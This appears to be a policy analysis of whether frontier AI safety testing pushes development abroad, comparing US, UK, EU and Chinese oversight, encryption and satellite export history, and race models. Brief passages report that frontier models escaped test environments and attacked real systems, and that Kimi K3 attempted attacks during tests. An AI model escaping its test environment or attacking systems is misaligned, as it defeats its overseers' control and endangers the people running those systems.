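His point about open-weight models has some force against Amodei, since nobody can recall such a model if a later inspection finds a fault. He notes that users downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months. His point is much weaker against the American testing scheme, which doesn't cover open-weight models.

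The race to superintelligence is a better reason to fear short delays. If the first country to get there gained a permanent advantage, losing by a week would be as bad as losing by a year. Even then, a halt in research would change the winner only if it lasted longer than the lead. At the lowest plausible estimate for Kimi K3, the lead was 84 days. A 30-day halt would have left 54 days of it, while a halt for the 90 days in the May draft would have erased it.

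## Does oversight move AI development to other countries?

Testing could send business abroad even if it left the American lead intact. A developer might move to a country that doesn't test, customers might switch to foreign models, or foreign governments might fund their own models. People have warned of this since at least 2023, so there is now some record of what developers, customers and governments have done since.

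### When a move would pay

A developer gains by moving to another country only if the compliance costs it avoids are greater than the cost of the move plus the profit from any market it gives up. If the rule still applies after the move, the developer avoids none of those compliance costs.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit from American customers, and testing costs it $500 million a year in delayed sales and staff time. If the United States tests every model sold there, a developer that moves its training to Abu Dhabi still loses the $500 million a year and also has to pay for the move. It could avoid the test by giving up its American customers, but it would lose $10 billion a year to save $500 million. If the United States tested only models trained in the country, the developer could move, keep its American customers and avoid the test. A move that cost $2 billion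 would then pay for itself in four years.

The main proposals for compulsory rules would cover models based on where companies sell them. Demis Hassabis's plan would require frontier models to pass tests before deployment in the United States, wherever they were developed. The European Union's AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, including those trained elsewhere. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a developer can refuse it without moving to another country. If a developer did refuse, moving wouldn't protect its government contracts.

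### Threats to leave and actual moves

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. That would have meant withdrawing a service rather than moving a laboratory. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The act became law in 2024, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Paris and Munich.

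In August 2024, Jason Kwon of OpenAI gave a similar warning about SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

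SB 53, the milder law California passed a year later, is only a weak test of the prediction because it requires little beyond disclosure. Threats like Kwon's are generally poor evidence because they are easy to make and may win concessions even if the company has no intention of leaving. There is no public record of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training abroad to avoid safety testing.

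Britain tried to attract the frontier developer Anthropic in 2026, but not because of testing. The Pentagon had punished the company for keeping two limits on military use of its models, and British officials then drew up proposals for it. According to AI News, these ranged from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing there, and the prime minister's office backed them. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain. The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026) reported that it was expanding there by mid-April. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, which summarises the original Financial Times story, still described the company as based in San Francisco.

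A company would be unlikely to move to Britain to avoid testing, since UK AISI is better funded than CAISI. The episode suggests that a government can make another country more attractive to a company by punishing it, even if the other country tests just as much. Anthropic responded by adding staff in London, but it did not relocate.

Companies in other industries have occasionally moved to avoid American rules. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) cites a Commerce Department survey of the space industry, published in 2014, in which 23 companies, 1.9% of those that answered the question, said export rules had caused them to move production or research abroad. About ten times as many said the rules had encouraged foreign competitors to offer products free of American controls. If AI companies behaved similarly, losing customers to foreign competitors would be a much bigger problem than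 laboratories moving abroad.

### What holds developers in place

An encryption company can move easily because it needs little more than programmers and their code. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) gives the example of Silent Circle, which moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. A frontier AI developer also needs an enormous number of chips and enough electricity to run them.

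Few places can supply both the computing power and the electricity that frontier AI needs. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, said that Europe lacks large data centres and enough power generation, and that Germany's generation has fallen back to its 1985 level. The Gulf states have more energy to spare, but their data centres need American chips, whose export the US government controls. A developer can also rent computing power abroad without moving its headquarters, but if the testing rule applies to sales, it can't avoid a test by doing either.

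Money and people are easier to move than data centres, but they have mostly stayed too. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in the United States, and Britain offered to host a second listing alongside it. Few researchers of Chinese origin have left the United States, according to Zilan Qian's figures.

Export law is a further obstacle, and the US government can tighten it at short notice. Sending a model's weights to a new headquarters abroad is an export, and officials could require a licence for it in a letter like the one that Anthropic received in June. A developer that wanted to leave to avoid US oversight would then need the government's permission to take its weights. The law can't stop its engineers from resigning and starting again in another country, but they would have to leave the weights behind.

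Companies have found ways around export controls before. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that American companies including RSA and Sun had bought foreign encryption expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. An AI company with a large foreign laboratory, such as Google, whose DeepMind division has its headquarters in London, could try something similar. This would help Google avoid an export control on work done in California, but not a test that applied to every model sold to Americans.

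Counts of companies that leave the country would miss some displacement. A founder who dislikes American rules may start a company in Singapore rather than move one there. This matters less for frontier testing than for rules that affect every start-up, because a new company is usually years away from training a model powerful enough to qualify for testing.

### Weaker rules or wider ones

Governments that compete for business may enter what economists call a race to the bottom. One country relaxes a rule to attract companies, its neighbours do the same to keep theirs, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they wanted. Ship registration is the usual example. An owner can register a ship in Panama, follow Panama's rules and still trade with ports all over the world. Such a race can happen only if companies can move cheaply and the rules they face depend on where they are registered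 or do their work.

Strict rules in a large market can spread to other places instead of driving companies away. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers met the limits to keep their Californian buyers, and other states then found it easier to adopt the same ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has described a similar Brussels effect, in which companies apply European rules worldwide. It requires a market too valuable to abandon, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a product that costs less to make to one standard everywhere than in a separate version for each market.

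Developers can only partly separate the American market from foreign ones. Training is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train one model for Americans and another for everyone else. If an American test reveals a weakness and the developer retrains the model to correct it, customers in Brazil will probably get the improvement too. Release dates are much easier to vary by country. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about regulation, and released them elsewhere. A developer could likewise launch a model in India while Americans waited for their government to finish testing it. Officials who feared foreign hackers would then need a rule that also covered foreign releases. Separating customers by nationality is much harder, as Anthropic found in June when it had to switch off two models for everyone.

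Two decisions suggest that the threat of companies leaving can weaken rules even if none of them moves, though both decisions had other causes as well. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, after months of industry complaints about competitiveness.

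### What foreigners said and did after the June shutdown

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June gave foreign governments and companies an unusually clear reason to look for alternatives. European commentators called it a "wake-up call", according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the episode showed why Europe needed more "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on technology that a foreign government can cut off.

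European researchers disagreed about how Europe should secure access to frontier AI. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips on the scale of Europe's aircraft industry. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't build a competitor to Mythos or Fable. He preferred to secure access through contracts, using investment in data centres and the threat of trade measures as leverage. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers, because commercial companies might stop publishing open-weight models.

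In India, Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged the government to get organisations to adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. He didn't want it to spend tens of billions of dollars on a frontier model because he thought the money had better uses. Pratyush Kumar, chief executive of the Indian developer Sarvam AI, called the ban a "good instigation" for people to see the need for sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country or company can run and improve itself. Sarvam sells such systems, so Kumar had reason to welcome the interest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) quotes both men.

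None of these people announced new spending, and some plans that sounded like responses to the shutdown had begun earlier. The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to stop Europe's access to important AI from depending on foreign states, came out earlier in June and appears to predate the shutdown. *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) predicted that Brussels would treat the shutdown as a vindication of its plans. In Britain, *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) described a series of announcements about computing power at London Tech Week. Anthropic switched off its models on the Friday evening of that week, too late to have prompted the announcements.

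Businesses seemed less alarmed than officials. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites agreements that the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica made with Google Cloud. Both dated from May, so they can't show how either company reacted to the shutdown. But the article also quotes Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research as saying that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. The EU estimates that it relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure.

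Few customers had much to lose at that point. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and according to IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), probably no European company had yet built its business around it. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models or models from OpenAI and Google. A year-long shutdown, or the shutdown of a model that hospitals relied on, would give customers a stronger incentive to buy elsewhere.

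The shutdown may have done more harm to Washington's ability to persuade other countries. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the United States will struggle to talk other governments out of using Chinese models now that they have seen an American "kill switch". China's leaders took advantage of the contrast. In July, President Xi Jinping promised continued support for open-source models and described AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). China also launched a Shanghai-based international AI organisation, which many analysts see as a rival to an American-led coalition on chips and AI supplies.

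All these reactions were to an order that cut off access. Europeans had not complained in the same way when UK AISI and CAISI tested American models before release.

### Who uses Chinese models, and why

The best public figures on the use of Chinese models come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to models from many companies. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025. They passed 30% in the week of 8 February 2026 and stayed above it, reaching 46% in some weeks. *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも* (一色, 2026) cites CNBC as reporting that their share was 48% by the last week of June.

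American companies use Chinese models heavily. In July, 58% of the tokens they processed through OpenRouter went to these models. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal-software company Harvey among the American users. Customers don't always know that a product uses a Chinese model. When the programming tool Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March, it didn't mention that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which an outside developer discovered within a day.

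Most of this growth came before the June shutdown. In late November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models had led the weekly rankings for 30 consecutive weeks. That means their lead began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The figures for February are less certain. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* also cites CNBC but gives a share of only 6% to 13% for that month. Even if the lower figure is right, Chinese models had overtaken American ones before the shutdown.

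Price explains the change better than testing does. Chinese open models on OpenRouter cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions of dollars. The differences are large even among models that do similarly well on programming tasks:

| Model | Country | Price of a million tokens in and a million out |
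|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | $60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | $35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | $30 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $18 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $5.80 |

Testing adds very little to these prices. A company that pays $5.80 for work that would cost $30 with an American model would probably make the same choice if that model had come out a month earlier. Many companies are also trying to spend less. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 cites a June report by the bank UBS that about 60% of businesses had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is to send only difficult work to the most expensive models.

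The growth in use of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is harder to separate from the shutdown because Z.ai released it on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Its daily use on Vercel, a platform for running web applications, grew about 27-fold in the first week. Some of those customers may have been looking for a substitute for Fable 5. Harpreet Arora, who works on Vercel's AI services, attributed the trend to price and said that customers were sending tasks that didn't need the best model to the cheapest adequate one.

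Price isn't the whole explanation either. The state-run Global Times notes that DeepSeek's traffic was still growing quickly in October, two months after the company sharply raised the prices of its latest flagship models. Companies also like having a model that nobody can withdraw. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that a technology company wouldn't want to hand its core abilities to a "black box" it couldn't control. According to a report from the spring, Chinese models already made up 41% of Hugging Face's downloads before the June shutdown strengthened his argument.

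These figures overstate how much business American developers have lost. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare prices, while a large bank is more likely to buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those purchases don't appear in the data. 一色 warns that the service doesn't represent American AI use as a whole. The figures also count tokens rather than revenue. If Chinese models processed half of all tokens at a fifth of the American price, they would account for only a sixth of revenue.

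Using a Chinese open-weight model doesn't necessarily send data or money to China. In August, for example, the American software company Ollama began offering Kimi K3 from servers in the United States and Europe, and promised not to keep customers' data. China still gains influence when programmers everywhere build on its models, but a customer who already has the weights doesn't depend on the Chinese government the way Fable 5's customers depended on the US government.

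### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Critics of the June order soon compared it with American limits on the export of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s Americans could use a web browser with 128-bit keys, but the export version had only 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have 2^88 times as many keys to try against the American version.

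The US government didn't expect export controls to keep strong encryption from foreigners forever. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), it wanted to delay its spread and to monitor and influence what companies developed. So the existence of foreign encryption products doesn't by itself prove that the controls failed.

In 1999 Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. Some foreign companies advertised their freedom from American export rules. The British firm JCP called export versions of American tools "crippled", and the Estonian firm Cybernetica promised customers that it had no "political" restrictions on key length.

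The German company Brokat is the best example of a business that grew because of American export controls on encryption. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get from Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998, four years after its founding, it had about half of the European market for internet banking software and had begun selling other products. Indian officials also considered requiring their country's banks to buy Indian security software, because they thought the software exported from America was too weak.

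The survey doesn't show how much of the foreign growth the controls caused. It counted products, not sales. The internet was creating demand everywhere, and foreign researchers were already skilled enough to submit ten of the 15 candidates for the next American encryption standard. The Israeli company Check Point led the world market for firewalls, yet it made 45% of its revenue in the United States, where export controls didn't hold back its American competitors. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research.

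Seventeen years later, Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey. They wrote that the original had shown that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption abroad. But Hoffman and colleagues, who conducted the original, had concluded only that foreign development was continuing and spreading to more countries.

The newer survey found 865 products, of which 546 (63%) came from outside the United States, compared with 41% in December 1997. Neither count was complete, but the comparison weakens the case that export controls caused foreign competition, because Washington relaxed the controls in January 2000 and most of the years between the two counts came after that. Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the list, which suggests that many foreign companies didn't keep any advantage the controls had given them. The United States still made more encryption products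 than any other country, including the most widely used ones.

The encryption export controls denied foreigners a strong product or gave them a weakened one, while a test that ends in general release does neither. The rules of January 2000 are closer to testing. They made most exports much easier but kept a government review of encryption products before sale, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The continued success of American products suggests that developers could tolerate such a review. But it was much narrower than a test of a frontier model, so it doesn't show that they could tolerate every kind of review.

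AI is also harder to copy than encryption was. A good programmer with a textbook could write strong encryption software, whereas building a frontier model takes a data centre. Solicitors Journal points out that a developer that sells access to its model over the internet can cut off a customer, which nobody could do to someone who had downloaded an encryption program. But these differences apply mainly to closed models, because someone who can't use Fable 5 can still download an open model such as Kimi K3.

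### Satellites after 1999

American satellite makers faced long waits as well as refusals, which makes their experience more relevant to testing. In the 1990s two American companies, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped a Chinese rocket company work out why its launches had failed. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons, starting in 1999.

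The American share of the market then fell on every measure in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007):

| Measure | US share before the change | US share, 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% |
| Communications satellites in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% |

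*Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, by the Aerospace Industries Association, an industry lobby, gave a much steeper fall in the American share, from 73% to 27%. The smallest drop in the table, ten percentage points, is probably the fairest guide to competitiveness because it leaves out low-orbit satellites. American companies launched large groups of these in the late 1990s for telephone networks such as Iridium, which temporarily raised the American share. With them included, the decline is 19 points.

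The government rejected fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because licences took so long. Permission to share technical help with foreigners took more than three months on average. According to The Space Review, the operator Arabsat gave two satellite orders to the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that American export rules would delay delivery.

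American controls also pushed other countries to develop their own technology, according to a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Young (2009), who presented the group's findings in *Record Testimony*, named India as an example. He accepted that these countries would have developed the technology eventually, but he thought the controls had sped them up. By then 38 countries controlled their own communications satellites. He also thought the American government was restricting technology that buyers could easily get elsewhere.

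Hoffner, writing for the same think tank in 2020, disputes much of this story. The American share was already returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the same strict controls were still in force. The bankruptcies of Iridium and another satellite-telephone company, Globalstar, and the collapse of the internet boom in 2000 and 2001 also hurt American manufacturers around the time the rules changed. The figures from before the change are misleading too, because the industry records revenue in the year of launch, and many satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 had been on order since the early 1990s, when ITAR still applied.

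He is just as sceptical about the European satellites that manufacturers advertised as "ITAR-free". The most successful model turned out to contain American parts for which suppliers had failed to get licences, and by 2013 its maker had abandoned the whole range.

Hoffner's figures make it hard to argue that the controls permanently damaged the American share, but they don't show that the controls were harmless. As he acknowledges, the share might have been even higher without them, and 2013 was a single year in an industry whose results swing with a few large orders. Companies still reported losing between $988 million and $2 billion in foreign sales from 2009 to 2012. Young's conclusion that the controls sped up competition that was coming anyway fits both sets of evidence reasonably well.

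The satellite makers' losses show that a government can drive customers away by approving sales slowly, even if it approves almost all of them. A 30-day test of an AI model should do less damage, because it happens once per model, before anyone has the product. A satellite company needed permission for individual foreign deals, and its customer could buy from a European competitor while waiting. Washington's system for AI would become more like the satellite one if officials had to approve each foreign customer. They have already begun to clear trusted partners by name, and in June they required a licence for every foreigner.

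## Do other countries test their models, and could they test together?

Chinese law already requires a review before a chatbot reaches the public, and that review can take longer than the 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409. But Chinese officials mainly check whether a model's answers are acceptable, while American and British testers mainly measure what the model can do. The case against testing rests on the assumption that developers in rival countries don't carry a similar burden, and for China that is only partly true.

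### China's review before public release

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers almost any popular chatbot.

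A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the assessment. The developer draws up at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, unfair business practices and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

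The process can be slow. Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were questioning the models directly, and that one company in Hangzhou needed two attempts and several months to pass.

None of the 31 risks concerns how well a model can break into a network. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only in-house, and they arguably don't cover weights published for foreigners to download. Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the British and American tests, so if Chinese officials checked for this, they evidently didn't make Moonshot fix it.

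MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt its review to restrict models for safety reasons. China already has the legal framework, but it would need different tests. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the safety benchmark Chinese authorities had started building by July addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

Chinese regulators are paying more attention to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A policy issued in May tells developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and officials are drafting a compulsory safety standard. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, CNA reports. American developers had disclosed such incidents over the summer.

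### Beijing's plans for its most capable models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China might limit foreign access to its best models (carried in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Officials led by the commerce ministry had reportedly discussed the idea with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The limits might cover both closed and open-weight models, though perhaps only future ones. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and it was unclear whether the limits would take effect.

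Part of the motive was fear of American models. Two of the sources said Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. The Straits Times also describes a proposal that Chinese legal experts discussed in May. Under the proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the government, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

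The plan became more definite on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights or other core technology if the model met any of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
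- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or use.

Epoch AI estimates that no released Chinese model meets the training condition, but that four, including Kimi K3, meet the size condition. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish quickly.

The licensing rules were still a draft in November, but exporters had to register these exports beforehand from the day of the announcement. It isn't clear whether publishing weights online counts as an export. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open releases.

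The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

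These companies may have been adapting to a rule that didn't yet exist, much as OpenAI did in June when it limited GPT-5.6. But the draft can't explain everything Ding and Anderson describe. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before it published the weights in August, two months before the draft. Alibaba may also have kept its weights private to earn more from the model.

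A Chinese developer that needs an export licence can't simply release its model abroad while American companies wait for their own government, even though an export control isn't a safety test. The delay might even be longer in China. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional case in which Beijing tells officials to evaluate a powerful model before release, and they keep evaluating it because nobody wants the blame for an attack. American officials have the same incentive, but the executive order gives them a time limit.

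### What Xi Jinping and Gao Wen said

At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency-response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He also encouraged open source. The speech states policy and doesn't create any legal duty, though officials and companies will cite it to support their own plans.

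Some of China's language about controlling AI is ambiguous. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, explains that Chinese officials once used "controllable" to mean state control over AI, and still don't always use it to refer to the danger of AI escaping human control. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content. But the phrase about human control is the standard Chinese wording for the broader danger of AI escaping that control.

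Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. He disagrees with people who took Xi's line about open source as a promise that Chinese developers would keep publishing their weights. The October draft supports his view. He also argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must have considered the risk acceptable.

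Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, gave his opinion that "development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had published essays about the pace of AI development two days earlier. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao as saying that China shouldn't restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another".

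Gao objected mainly to a slowdown. He accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals, and a government would have to test a model to know whether it could do either. Amodei's essay proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities, so Gao might well oppose a long review. Another speaker, Gong Ke, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

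Chinese developers therefore face compulsory oversight, and the government is adding more. But there is no public sign that China requires the kind of hacking test that CAISI and UK AISI run before a release, so the burden on Chinese developers may not match the burden on American ones.

### European law and British testers

The European Union has strong legal powers over frontier models but leaves most of the testing to developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Chinese models took about twice that, so the Act applies to any of them on the European market. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model above this threshold.

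The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

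These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand access to a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say how strictly the Commission will use them.

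Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own demanding tests, but it depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as it discovered in September 2026, of the US government.

### The American request to test first

Politico first reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before American companies shared the models with partners.

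That reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in American government software is dangerous to share, even with a friendly agency, until someone has fixed those flaws. But British specialists might find dangers that the Americans missed.

The official also described the request as established policy for "every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American government, and the British may have received it second, so both could be true. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model at all, and said it was available only to certain American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said UK AISI could still test models that represented big jumps in ability.

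A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government played down the effect and said UK AISI was still working closely with the United States and the companies. That week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations, promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and calling for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

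The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models.

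Narayan didn't describe a binding agreement. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports. He was confident that UK AISI could test the latest generation of models, but he didn't say whether that included Mythos 5.1. The White House could make the same request again, and a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic in June would probably comply.

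### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to test their models. A country that tests loses 2 points to delays and staffing. If only one tests, both get 2 points of protection, because a dangerous model released in one country can harm the other. If both test, each gets 6 points of protection, because attackers no longer have an untested model to use instead. A country that tests alone also loses part of its lead to the other.

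The table gives one country's total in three versions of the game. In the first, a country that tests when its rival doesn't transfers 6 points' worth of lead to the rival. In the second, it transfers only 1 point. The third keeps the 1-point transfer and adds 2 points for a country that tests, because it can repair its own networks before anyone attacks them.

| What the two countries do | Large loss of lead | Small loss of lead | Small loss, with a benefit at home |
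|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| It tests, the rival doesn't | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| It doesn't test, the rival does | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss of lead is large, a country does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 points instead of 4 if the rival tests, and 0 instead of −6 if the rival doesn't. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries skip the test and get 0 points, although each would get 4 if both tested.

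When the loss is small, a country does best by copying its rival. Testing gets it 4 points instead of 3 if the rival tests, but −1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. With these numbers, a country should test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. The two governments want the same outcome and mainly need to reassure each other.

If testing has a benefit at home, a country does better by testing whether or not its rival does. It gets 6 points instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. It would still prefer the rival to test, but it has no reason to wait for an agreement.

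People who fear that testing gives China the lead are in effect describing the version with a large loss. A 30-day test probably causes a much smaller loss if research continues in the meantime, and repairs to software such as OpenBSD and Linux show that early access can bring benefits at home. The last version therefore best describes a short test. If officials stopped a company from using its own model during the review, or kept extending it, the game could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

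The two countries may also have different priorities. A government that is behind in AI might care more about catching up than about protection, while the one that is ahead has more to protect.

### The race in "Racing to the precipice"

In their 2013 paper "Racing to the precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more dangerous race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

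A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and capability can fall anywhere between 0 and *μ* with equal likelihood. Each of *n* teams then chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

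*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the danger. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. If it chose a higher level, the second-place team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. With complete enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows safety of only 0.3. This supports Amodei's view that a larger lead gives a country more room to be careful.

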